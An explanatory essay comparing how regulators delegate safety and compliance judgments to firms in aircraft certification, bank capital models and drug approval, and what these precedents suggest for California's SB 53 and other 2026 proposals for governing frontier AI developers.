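# Letting firms certify themselves when regulators lack expertise: aircraft, bank capital, drug approval and AI safety rules

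## What regulators hand over, and to whom

Governments regulate many technologies that the companies selling them understand better than officials do. Regulators often respond with delegation, formally transferring some of their own tasks to another body, often the regulated firm itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of Boeing and other manufacturers determine on its behalf whether an aircraft design meets its safety rules. Bank supervisors in many countries let large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may go on sale, but it bases its decisions on trials that the manufacturers run or pay for.

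Since January 2026 a California law known as SB 53 has required the largest developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to write and follow their own rules for preventing catastrophes. On 18 November 2026 the state government published recommendations that would partly reverse this approach. The state should set the baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The change needs legislation, and lawmakers could not propose new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported. Aviation, banking and medicine have decades of experience with such arrangements, including some serious failures, such as the two crashes of Boeing's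 737 MAX.

Self-certification means that a firm's own staff find that its product or conduct meets the standard. It is narrower than delegation. For example, a regulator that pays a university laboratory to test brake pads has delegated the testing, but the manufacturer has not certified its own product.

The usual reason for either practice is an expertise gap, meaning that the firm knows more about the technology than the regulator does and has better access to its inner workings. An agency that lacks people who can follow the engineering can hire or train them. An agency with excellent engineers may still have no access to the source code, loan files or raw test results held by a company, and it needs a legal right to inspect them rather than more staff. In AI the gap is wide in both knowledge and access. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as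 lead writer, describes SB 53 as a law built on trust in companies that "hold much of the relevant technical expertise", with public bodies empowered to verify the companies' claims.

### Five tasks in one approval

An approval involves five separate tasks. For a driving licence, the government writes the standard, a list of what a competent driver must be able to do. The candidate produces the evidence by driving on the road. An examiner judges compliance by comparing the drive with the list. The licensing authority decides whether to grant the licence, without which the candidate may not drive alone. Afterwards, the police check how licence holders drive, and a court can take the licence away.

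The licence is also an approval gate, a legal rule that an activity may not start until a public body approves it. Some regulated activities have no such gate, so firms can start without approval but may face penalties if something goes wrong.

Governments can hand over any one of the five tasks without handing over the others. In a driving test, the candidate always produces the evidence, which raises little concern because the examiner sits in the passenger seat and chooses the route. US federal rules also let states authorise outside testers, including employers, to give truck drivers the road test for a commercial licence. A haulage firm that tests its own drivers in this way judges compliance, while the state still writes the test, issues the licence and polices the roads. The arrangement would be much weaker if the firm could also choose the pass mark, although both versions would formally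 count as delegation to the employer.

### How the three arrangements began

The aviation arrangement is the oldest. The US government has used private persons to examine, test and inspect aircraft since at least 1927, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that set up the present system. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor began appointing "designees", individual engineers, inspectors and pilot examiners who did set tasks for the government while working for someone else. In the 1950s, as the industry grew quickly, it extended authority to whole organisations, at first makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It wanted to supplement its limited resources and draw on the manufacturers' knowledge. To reduce delays, a 1960s programme let approved repair stations sign off certain design modifications.

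By the 1990s the FAA was running several such programmes. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias 2021), a study for the US Congress, recounts that an advisory committee recommended replacing them with a single programme in 1998. The FAA adopted the idea in October 2005 as the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The ODA holder is usually the company, and the ODA unit is an identifiable group of two or more people inside the company who perform the FAA's functions. The rule also expanded the functions that the agency could delegate and removed the requirement that an organisation already hold an FAA certificate. Of 36 parties that commented on the proposal, eleven expressed general support and fourteen opposed it, including unions representing FAA inspectors and air traffic controllers. More than one commenter thought that the agency should hire more inspectors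 instead.

In the same document the FAA insisted that the programme "does not introduce any type of self-certification". It argued that members of an ODA unit act as representatives of the FAA's Administrator, that they are legally distinct from their employer while they do so, and that the Administrator can withdraw the authority at any time and for any reason. These rules affect who controls the authority, but the people who find that the manufacturer's product complies are still the manufacturer's employees, which is self-certification in the ordinary sense of the word. Congress evidently doubted that legal separation was enough. Elias reports that in December 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, it outlawed undue pressure on ODA unit members.

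The arrangement for banks grew out of a dispute over crude rules. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, negotiates minimum levels of capital, which national authorities write into law. Under its first accord, in 1988, each loan counted towards a total at a fixed percentage of its value, called its risk weight. Banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of that total. A $100 loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so the bank had to hold at least $8 against it, whether the company was thriving or close to collapse. A $100 home mortgage typically had a weight of 50%, so the minimum was $4.

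In 1993 the committee proposed similarly simple capital requirements for the risk that a bank's traded bonds, shares and currencies would lose value. Large banks objected that their own models already measured this risk more accurately. The committee partly conceded in January 1996, when it amended the accord to let a bank, with its supervisor's approval, base its requirement for trading risk on its own statistical model, known as an internal model. The model had to estimate the loss that the bank should exceed in only one out of a hundred ten-day periods. The committee multiplied this estimate by at least three, and by more if the bank's past estimates had too often been too low. Basel II, the revised accord of June 2004, extended the principle to ordinary lending. Approved banks could now estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a formula written by the committee turned the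 estimates into risk weights.

In drug regulation, by contrast, the regulator gained power over firms. A US law of 1938 required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, and they could start selling it if the agency raised no objection within a fixed period. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required firms to obtain FDA approval before sale. They also had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations, meaning studies that compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not.

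Congress left drug trials to the sponsor, the company that applies for approval. The FDA had never run the trials, so strictly speaking it delegated nothing. Likewise, when California passed SB 53, it had no AI inspectorate whose work it could transfer. In both cases the legislature gave the firm a task that a public body might have done, which raises the same practical questions about incentives and checks as a true transfer.

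### Who does which task

The table compares the three arrangements and SB 53 on the five tasks. The aviation column covers certification of a new airliner design by a manufacturer with an ODA, and the banking column covers internal models for loans.

| Task | Aviation | Basel II | US drug approval | Frontier AI under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | FAA | Basel Committee; national authorities adopt its rules | Congress and the FDA | The developer, on topics that the law lists |
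| Producing the evidence | The manufacturer | The bank, from its own loan records and models | The sponsor, which runs or pays for the trials | The developer; outside evaluators are optional |
| Judging compliance | Largely the manufacturer's ODA unit, on the FAA's behalf; the FAA can reverse its findings | The supervisor examines the model; the bank then calculates its own requirement | FDA reviewers | The developer; the Attorney General can sue later |
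| Deciding whether to allow the activity | FAA, which issues the type certificate | The supervisor approves the model; individual loans need no permission | FDA | The developer; there is no approval gate |
| Checking afterwards | FAA, with reports from airlines and manufacturers | The supervisor, with reports from the bank | FDA, with reports from sponsors, doctors and patients | The state, with incident reports from the developer |

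The FAA mainly delegates judgments of compliance. It still sets the standard for airliners, and it can write "special conditions" for an aircraft whose design has features the existing rules did not anticipate. Elias notes that fast change in cockpit automation has made the agency rely on these conditions more often, so a gap in expertise can affect the writing of rules as well as their application. For smaller aircraft, the FAA has also handed some of the standard-setting to industry. Makers of light sport aircraft, which have one or two seats, certify to industry consensus standards, and since the end of 2016 the rules for small aeroplanes have relied on industry design standards that the FAA approves. The FAA also delegates part of the decision to allow flight. Boeing's delegated authority, as Elias described it in 2021, included the airworthiness certification that every finished aircraft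 needs before it enters routine service.

Bank supervisors hand over the measurement of risk to the banks. The capital formula is public and the supervisor must approve the bank's model, but the bank supplies the numbers that go into the formula. In aviation, an engineer finds that a part either complies or does not, but a bank's estimate affects how much capital the bank must hold, and every reduction in the estimated risk lowers that amount. Total capital can be too low even if no single estimate is false.

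In drug approval, regulators delegate little beyond the production of evidence. The sponsor designs and pays for the trial, but the FDA sets the standard, assesses the results and decides whether to approve the drug. Of the three older arrangements, this one leaves the firm the fewest of the five tasks.

SB 53 gives the developer the first four rows. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, its own document on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The developer also defines its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards apply. The state supplies a list of ten topics, codified in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. One topic is how the developer incorporates national and international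 standards and industry best practice, but the list sets no minimum level of safety. The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or at release, and nobody has to approve them.

Under California's SB 53, a developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about it. A large developer that sets a lax threshold and keeps to it has therefore complied with this part of the law. In July 2025 lawmakers added a stronger check on the evidence, a duty to retain an outside evaluator, but removed it before final passage, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has since adopted such a duty. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*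 (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argued that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. California's advisers reached a similar position for the state a year later.

The bottom row looks the most alike across the columns because a public body is responsible for it in every case. That body always learns much of what it knows from the firms and their customers, so a regulator that has handed over the earlier tasks depends on the firms again when it looks for mistakes.

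### Why regulators hand work over

The most visible reason regulators delegate is a shortage of staff. The FAA's certification work grew five-fold over half a century, according to a 1993 report by Congress's audit office that the agency cited when it created the ODA. In 2021, by Elias's figures, the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff and oversaw about 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners had about 40 employees. Thirteen manufacturers held authority to conduct type certification of their own products. The shortage is hard to fix because public bodies hire on government salary scales while the firms they oversee compete for the same engineers, financial modellers and machine-learning researchers. Firms also want faster approval, because they lose money while a finished product waits, and their concern makes speed matter to legislators.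 In 2018 Congress directed the FAA to reduce certification delays, in part by making full use of its powers to delegate, but it repealed those provisions after the 737 MAX crashes. Firms also know their own products better. A company's staff work with its design files and test data every day, while an outsider has to ask for them and learn to read them, and the company has commercial reasons to release as little as it can. SB 53 allows for those reasons by letting developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

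Officials are less sure what the standard should be for frontier AI than they were in the older cases. Ziosi calls this an evidence dilemma, because early rules may entrench policies that do not work and late rules may leave the public exposed to serious harm. On this view, letting companies write the first draft of the rules is a way for the state to gather information, since the law requires them to disclose what they test and what they find, and the state can use those disclosures when it writes its own standards.

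## The case for delegating to those who know the technology

Supporters of delegation mostly accept that a firm has an incentive to approve its own product. They argue that a regulator can keep this incentive in check if it retains the power to set standards, check any finding and take back the work, and that delegation gives it expertise it could not hire. The FAA had to defend this position publicly in 2019, after two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people.

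### What the FAA said it had kept

Daniel Elwell (2019), then the FAA's acting head, told a House committee in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* that delegation "is not self-certification; the FAA retains strict oversight authority". He explained that the FAA identifies all the safety standards and makes all the key decisions for every new project. It also chooses how closely to involve itself in each part of a design, based on unusual features, gaps in existing standards and its confidence in the company. Only mature companies with a history of compliant designs could obtain an ODA, and each of the 79 organisations that then held one had to follow an FAA-approved procedures manual. The agency always kept some matters to itself, such as writing special conditions or judging that a design which departs from the letter of a rule is just as safe.

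The FAA had made the same denial when it created the ODA programme in 2005. Both denials were about who controls the authority, but Boeing's employees still made many of the findings of compliance.

Elwell also told senators in March 2019 that the FAA would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the work of its designees, according to the Associated Press' *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019). The new employees would have outnumbered the existing staff of its certification service by more than seven to one. But his estimate was for ending delegation entirely, and his leading critic in Congress was asking for less. Peter DeFazio, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, wanted more inspectors, mostly at the industry's expense, and a transparent way for employees to raise safety concerns, as FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends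 FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reported.

### The Special Committee's defence

Elaine Chao, the US transportation secretary, appointed five aviation experts to the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Their *Official Report of the Special Committee*, published in January 2020, called delegation "an appropriate and effective tool" and cautioned against any attempt to dismantle it systematically.

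One argument for delegation was that expertise goes out of date. FAA engineers often come from industry, but after some years at the agency they can lose touch with the latest methods, while designees use those methods every day. If that is right, the FAA could not close the gap permanently by hiring Boeing's engineers, because their knowledge would start to go out of date once they left Boeing.

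The committee also argued that delegating routine findings gives FAA staff more time for new technology and critical systems. About 7,500 private designees worked on the agency's behalf, compared with about 1,340 staff in its certification service. For the 737 MAX, the FAA and Boeing agreed on 93 certification plans. The FAA at first kept 58 and judged the other 35 suitable for Boeing's ODA unit, then adjusted the split over the five-year project as its confidence in the design and the unit changed.

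The committee's support was conditional. It wrote that delegation works when standards and oversight are effective and communication is good. Designees may not approve exemptions or unproven technologies. A team of FAA specialists audits each ODA in detail every two years, and the company must shield unit members from pressure over schedules and budgets. The committee conceded that commercial priorities could still conflict with safety, and it urged the FAA and industry to address concerns about undue pressure. It also asked the agency to clarify how and when its specialists and the unit's members should talk directly about technical concerns. This request suggests that FAA engineers were unsure when they could speak to unit members, which would make it hard for the agency to draw on the unit's expertise.

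The value of the committee's approval depends on the task Chao gave it, which was to review the process without looking for fault or evaluating the aircraft. It concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the certification process for the MAX, which can be read as a criticism of that process. DeFazio said that 346 people had died "because the system failed". Sam Graves, the senior Republican on DeFazio's committee, thought the report disproved the claim that the system was broken.

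### Did delegation make flying safer?

Elwell and the Special Committee both cited the safety record. Elwell counted one passenger death in US commercial aviation over ten years and more than 90 million flights. The committee reported that the US air carrier fatality rate fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers boarded in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019.

However, a good record under delegation does not show that delegation produced it. The FAA and its predecessors had been delegating for decades before 1996, so the existence of the practice alone cannot explain a fall since then. The committee credited a combination of improvements in technology, training, procedures and oversight. Elwell named automation as one of the most important reasons for the gains, in testimony printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The State of Airline Safety* (2019). Comparing countries does not help much,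 because Canada and the European Union also delegate parts of certification.

The figures make the trend look better than it was. Fiscal 1996 was an exceptionally bad year, in which American Airlines, ValuJet and TWA each lost an airliner and about 500 people died. The 2019 rate leaves out both MAX crashes, which happened in that fiscal year, because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft. The rate measures how safe it is to fly with a US airline, so it misses the worst recent failure of US certification.

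The FAA relied heavily on manufacturers' employees during a period when flying became very safe, so delegation on that scale is at least compatible with very few accidents. Showing that it improves safety would take different evidence, such as a comparison of how often these employees and FAA staff make errors in similar findings.

Calvin Scovel, the transport department's inspector general, told the same Senate hearing that his office had found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of the ODA programme (Aviation Today, 2019). Supporters can answer that this is a fault of execution. The Special Committee quoted a chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, who said during a 1973 congressional review that the problems with delegation had generally come from its implementation, not the concept. This is a fair answer, but it works only if regulators can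 in practice supervise delegated work well, and the 1973 remark suggests that this has long been difficult.

### Why the Basel Committee turned to banks' own models

Another reason for bank supervisors to use what firms knew was that their own simple rules rewarded risk. The ECB (2005) explained that under the 1988 accord, a loan's risk weight depended on the broad category of the borrower, such as a government, a bank or a company. Suppose a bank could lend $100 to a strong company and earn $1 a year after costs, or lend it to a weak company and earn $3 as long as the borrower kept paying. Both loans required $8 of capital, so the strong company's loan returned 12.5% on that capital and the weak company's 37.5%, before default losses.

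A bank that wanted to make the most of its capital would keep a loan to a weak company and sell a loan to a strong one. Its measured capital ratio would stay the same while its real risk rose. Economists call this regulatory capital arbitrage. Hall (2004), in *Basel II*, gave it as a reason the 1988 accord no longer worked as intended, and the Congressional Research Service's *The New Basel Capital Accord* listed it among the major problems the new accord was meant to address.

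Basel II tied the capital requirement to the borrower's risk of default. The committee's worked examples assume that a loan has two and a half years to run and that the bank would lose 45% of it in a default. On those assumptions, the 2004 formula requires about $1.20 of capital for a $100 loan to a large company if the bank estimates the chance of default within a year at 0.03%, about $7.40 at 1%, and about $15.40 at 10%. The old rule required $8 in all three cases. Under the new formula, a bank that replaces good borrowers with bad ones must hold more capital, provided that it estimates their risk honestly.

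The committee could have written finer categories itself, and it did so for banks without approved models, using grades from credit-rating agencies. But many borrowers have no such grade. Their bank has their accounts and payment history, and may have lent to them for years. The argument for internal models was therefore that the bank that made a loan usually has the best information about it.

In *Basel II*, the Basel Committee also said it expected the accord to promote stronger risk management at banks, which it counted among the major benefits. A 2004 speech published by the BIS, the Basel institution that hosts the committee, described this as a neglected channel of influence, since capital rules were usually not the tightest constraint on individual decisions at leading banks. To qualify, a bank had to use its estimates in its own lending and risk management, as well as in its reports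 to supervisors. A bank that understated a borrower's risk to save capital would then also mislead its own loan officers.

This is probably the cleverest part of the design, because it tries to make honesty useful to the firm. Banks still have an incentive to skew the numbers in their favour, and researchers later found evidence that some did. The committee also knew that its evidence was thin. Himino, in the BIS's quarterly review, described its standards as practical solutions, given the limited data available.

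### Two theories and their conditions

Legal scholars have worked out more carefully when such arrangements should succeed. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed a model they called enforced self-regulation. Under this model, each company writes rules for its own hazards. After interest groups have had a chance to comment, a public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too lax. The company then pays for an internal compliance group, and government inspectors mostly check whether that group is independent and tough enough. If managers overrule the group, its head must tell the agency. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, as breaking the government's own rules would be.

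Ayres and Braithwaite expected that rules written by a firm would fit it, and that the firm could update them faster than a legislature could. They expected managers to take their own rules more seriously, and company inspectors to know better than outsiders where to look. They also saw that firms would try to write loopholes, that agencies would have many rulebooks to read, and that no internal group could be fully independent.

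The proposal in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* depends on a strong state. The regulator starts with persuasion but must be able to move up through warnings and fines to revoking the firm's licence. Public interest groups need access to the regulator's information so that they can object if the regulator grows too close to the industry. The ODA units that certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf from inside manufacturers are much like the compliance groups in the proposal, and both have rules against pressure from management, although the FAA still writes the safety standards for airliners.

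Regulators need less technical expertise under management-based regulation, which requires a firm to analyse its hazards and plan how to control them. In "Management-Based Regulation" (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished this approach from rules that require a particular technology and rules that set a result but leave the method to the firm. American food regulators adopted it in the 1990s, when they required meat, poultry and seafood processors to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each point, monitor them and keep records.

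Coglianese and Lazer argued that requiring firms to write plans makes most sense where firms differ and results are hard to measure. If the regulator can easily measure results, it should require a particular result. If firms are much alike and the remedy is known, it can prescribe the remedy. They also warned that a firm may write a good plan and then neglect it, so the more its interests differ from the public's, the more the government needs to require and inspect what the firm actually does.

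Management-based regulation suits frontier AI partly because the risks are hard to measure, since nobody can observe how close a model came to causing a catastrophe that did not happen. The argument that firms vary too much for uniform rules applies less well, because a handful of companies train broadly similar models by broadly similar methods. A better reason not to prescribe safety measures is that nobody yet knows which ones work. SB 53 is close to management-based regulation, as it requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It falls short of enforced self-regulation because no agency has to approve the framework.

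### The argument for AI developers

The usual case for letting AI developers write the rules is that they know the technology and it changes quickly. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher, who thinks the approach is failing, accepts that there was a reasonable case for it at the start, because the companies understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep pace. Gallagher also reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, since the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

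Her article criticises Google's safety testing with an example that also shows how quickly a fixed rule could become outdated. In February 2026 an updated mode of Google's Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. If a law had used such a test to separate ordinary models from dangerous ones, legislators might have had to rewrite the law within months.

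The companies gave a similar reason for keeping their promises flexible. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), they said their approaches might evolve with the science and promised to explain any changes publicly. Supporters think it is fair to let firms revise their rules quickly if they do so openly.

A promise is more useful if somebody can enforce it. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. For purely voluntary promises, the obvious enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and since the late 1990s the FTC has used that power against firms that published privacy policies and did not follow them. It did not need a detailed privacy statute, because it could hold each company to its own policy.

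Six technology companies made voluntary promises of this kind at the White House on 29 September, when they signed the Joint Commitment, which covers internal controls and outside audits. Juan Londoño (2026), a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation of frontier AI, though he thought it left other questions about governing the technology unanswered.

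The FTC could hold companies to such a pledge only where its promises are public and precise. A lawyer could check a promise like "We test for dangerous capabilities before release", but there is almost nothing to check in "we take safety seriously". The Joint Commitment carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. If the results stay private, the FTC may never learn that a company has broken its word. Londoño seems aware of this problem, since he had criticised a separate, voluntary White House framework for testing AI in comments headed "Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won’t Reassure Anyone" (Cato Institute, *Cato’s Londoño*).

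Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the pledge leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Publication does not remove this limit. The FTC can punish a company for breaking a promise, but it cannot use the law on deception to make the company promise more. Ayres and Braithwaite would have an agency send weak rules back to the firm, but neither SB 53 nor the Joint Commitment includes that step.

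## The case against letting firms judge themselves

Critics of self-certification doubt that regulators can make good use of the powers they keep. The FAA can reverse any finding by a manufacturer's staff, and a bank supervisor can reject a bank's model, but officials must first notice that something is wrong, and critics expect them to miss a lot.

A firm that judges itself can gain a lot from a finding that is only slightly too lenient. Suppose a bank lends $10 billion to large companies whose true chance of default within a year is 1%. Under the Basel II formula, it must hold about $7.40 of capital for every $100 lent. If the bank estimates the chance at 0.75% instead, the requirement falls to about $6.60, and the bank needs about $76 million less capital in total.

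AI developers have more at stake. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, and about 80% of that cannot be cancelled. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, the Common Dreams opinion article that gives these figures, calls such commitments "a powerful incentive against any pause". A safety test that delays a release also delays revenue, while the developer must still pay for computing.

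The regulator often cannot detect the leniency. Out of 1,000 such borrowers, about ten should default each year if the true chance is 1%, and seven or eight if it is 0.75%. Chance alone typically moves the number up or down by about three, and a recession moves it much further. A supervisor who sees eight defaults in a year learns very little about which estimate was right. Finding out would take many years of records, and by then the bank may have replaced the model. When an engineer judges that pilots will notice a warning light, or an AI developer judges that a model falls short of a capability threshold, officials may have no comparable numbers to check.

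The people who make these judgments also depend on the firm for their pay and promotion. An engineer who raises a doubt late in a project holds up colleagues and annoys managers, so staff can become lenient without being ordered to. Some of Boeing's delegated staff reported pressure of this kind. Government engineers have managers too, but those managers do not lose sales when an engineer withholds approval.

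Finally, regulators lose skill when they stop doing the work. An engineer who has spent ten years reading test summaries is worse at spotting a weak test than one who runs tests every week. The agency then looks less competent than the firm, which becomes a reason to delegate more. The Special Committee treated the fading knowledge of FAA engineers as a reason to delegate, but a critic could reply that it fades partly because designees do so much of the work. Both explanations are plausible, but the claim that delegation erodes skill relies more on reasoning than on measurement.

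Governments have had little AI expertise to lose. Hatheway (2026) wrote in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector.

### Lying, optimism and capture

Critics often do not distinguish between deliberate misreporting, honest optimism under commercial pressure, and regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. A remedy for one may do little about the others.

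Volkswagen deliberately misreported the emissions of its diesel cars. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on ordinary roads. The company had programmed its cars to detect the official laboratory test and to control their emissions fully only while it ran. A government laboratory that repeated the same test would have passed the cars too. The researchers found the problem because they measured emissions on the road, which Volkswagen had not prepared for.

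Honest optimism is harder to catch because the person who makes the error believes the result. "Explaining Bargaining Impasse" (1997), by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, describes an experiment in which pairs of volunteers read the same evidence from a lawsuit. An injured motorcyclist was seeking $100,000. One volunteer played the motorcyclist and the other the defendant, and each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for accuracy. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more on average. The gap was much smaller when volunteers learned their role only after reading the evidence, which suggests that the bias affected how they read it. Unlike the volunteers, safety engineers have training and professional standards, but an engineer who knows the launch date while reading an ambiguous test result is in a similar position, with much more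 at stake.

Capture affects the regulator and can happen without any delegation. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. If a rule costs each of 100 million people a dollar a year and brings ten firms $10 million each, few of those people have reason to study it, but every firm has reason to hire lobbyists and fund campaigns. Part of Stigler's evidence was the weight limits US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. State legislatures set these limits without delegating anything to the railways.

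Firms can also try to choose a weak regulator. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran a cryptocurrency business, urged Congress to put digital assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In *Of course the government should regulate AI*, the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik attributed this to the agency's chronic lack of money, since the obvious alternative, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was well funded and sceptical of crypto. He had similar suspicions about OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing unit, the main US regulator of AI. Virtually every AI company belongs to a standards consortium run by the unit's parent agency, but this is weak evidence of industry control because standards bodies normally include the firms whose products they cover.

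Fines and criminal penalties can deter an executive who knows that a report is false, but they have much less effect on an engineer who believes a wrong one. Having somebody else make the judgment helps counter optimism, as does making the firm commit before a test to what would count as failure. Neither measure does much about capture, since a captured regulator can appoint friendly judges and accept easy tests. Published decisions, secure funding and access for outside groups protect better against capture.

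Stigler's theory is also a problem for the critics, because he was explaining why public regulation serves industry. Anyone who cites capture against delegation therefore needs a reason to think that a public agency would resist it better. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a proposal published in Lawfare, defends an industry-funded regulator on these grounds. It accepts that capture is a real concern but notes that every regulatory scheme faces it, and argues that a formal body with a role for government would be more open than today's lobbying.

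### Steele, Wheeler and Khan on AI

Much of the argument about AI in 2026 concerned self-regulatory organisations, private bodies that write and enforce rules for the firms in an industry. The usual American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the SEC supervises. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

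Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, wrote about AI self-regulation in an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, on 23 September. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) used the financial system as a precedent and concluded that a self-regulatory organisation could play a narrow role but could not replace public oversight. He also worried that the government, in its hurry to act, might lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

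The history of such bodies in finance gives this view some support, even as told by the Cato Institute, which is on the other side of politics. In the 1930s Congress left much of the policing of stock exchanges and brokers to their own organisations, with the SEC ready to step in, and in 1975 it gave the SEC much greater control over their rules. Cato, which thinks some of this shift was justified, described the SEC as moving "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". It also noted that the private bodies may still do much of the daily work and keep much of the expertise. FINRA is therefore a model of industry regulation under close public control, which is more demanding than the Joint Commitment.

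Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator who criticised the Joint Commitment, had already argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest. His main precedent is telecommunications. He recounted for Brookings that the US Telecommunications Act of 1996 turned his old agency from a manager of monopolies into a referee between competitors, but did not address the emerging internet. In an earlier Brookings article with Blair Levin, *With AI we need both competition and safety*, he called for an enforceable agreement on safety standards that apply equally to every company. Without one, they expected a "race to the bottom", in which companies that cut corners profit and everyone else suffers. By this argument, even a developer with honest staff might lower its standards to keep up with a rival, so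 better judgment inside the firm would not be enough.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in an interview reported in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Her main example was Meta, which began setting up ways to oversee itself around 2018. Khan thinks it did so mostly to forestall government scrutiny. In her account, jury trials later revealed that Meta was concealing evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers.

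Khan wants governments to start with existing laws. Product liability law covers defective goods, tort law covers negligence, and consumer protection law covers unfair and deceptive practices. IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* reports that, in the same interview, she cited past FTC cases against companies with poor cybersecurity as an analogy. She also asks Congress to consider compulsory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision, and breaking up the largest AI companies to remove conflicts of interest.

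The Meta case is better evidence about voluntary promises than about delegation, because no agency was approving Meta's procedures or auditing its staff, as the FAA does with an ODA. Khan's examples of successful public regulation include banks, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where firms do much of the technical work. These examples support her call for a public authority with real power, but they do not show that it could regulate without the firms' evidence.

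Her proposal to enforce existing law does have an advantage when officials lack expertise. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents, and each side can hire experts to explain them, so nobody has to write a detailed technical standard in advance. But courts mostly act after harm has occurred, and no company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

### Would public rules do better?

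A regulator that knows less than the firm may also get a rule wrong if it writes the rule alone. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting AI risks or judging whether developers have dealt with them, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Critics of self-certification therefore have to show that public rules would do better, and examples of private failure are not enough to show this.

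Suppose the true risk of some activity is 4 on a scale of 0 to 20. The firm could measure it accurately but reports 2. The regulator is honest but poorly informed, so its estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 12. The firm's answer will often be closer to the truth, but it will always err in the direction that endangers the public. A regulator that knows roughly how much firms understate risk can correct for it, much as the Basel Committee did when it multiplied banks' estimates of trading losses by at least three. That correction requires a record of past estimates and outcomes, which banks have for daily trading but AI developers do not have for catastrophes.

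Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued that a regulator may not need precise estimates. In "The dog and the frisbee", a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros, he observed that catching a frisbee looks like a hard physics problem, yet a dog can do it by running so that its angle of sight to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Bank regulation had instead become more complex, with the Basel accord growing from 30 pages in 1988 to 347 in 2004.

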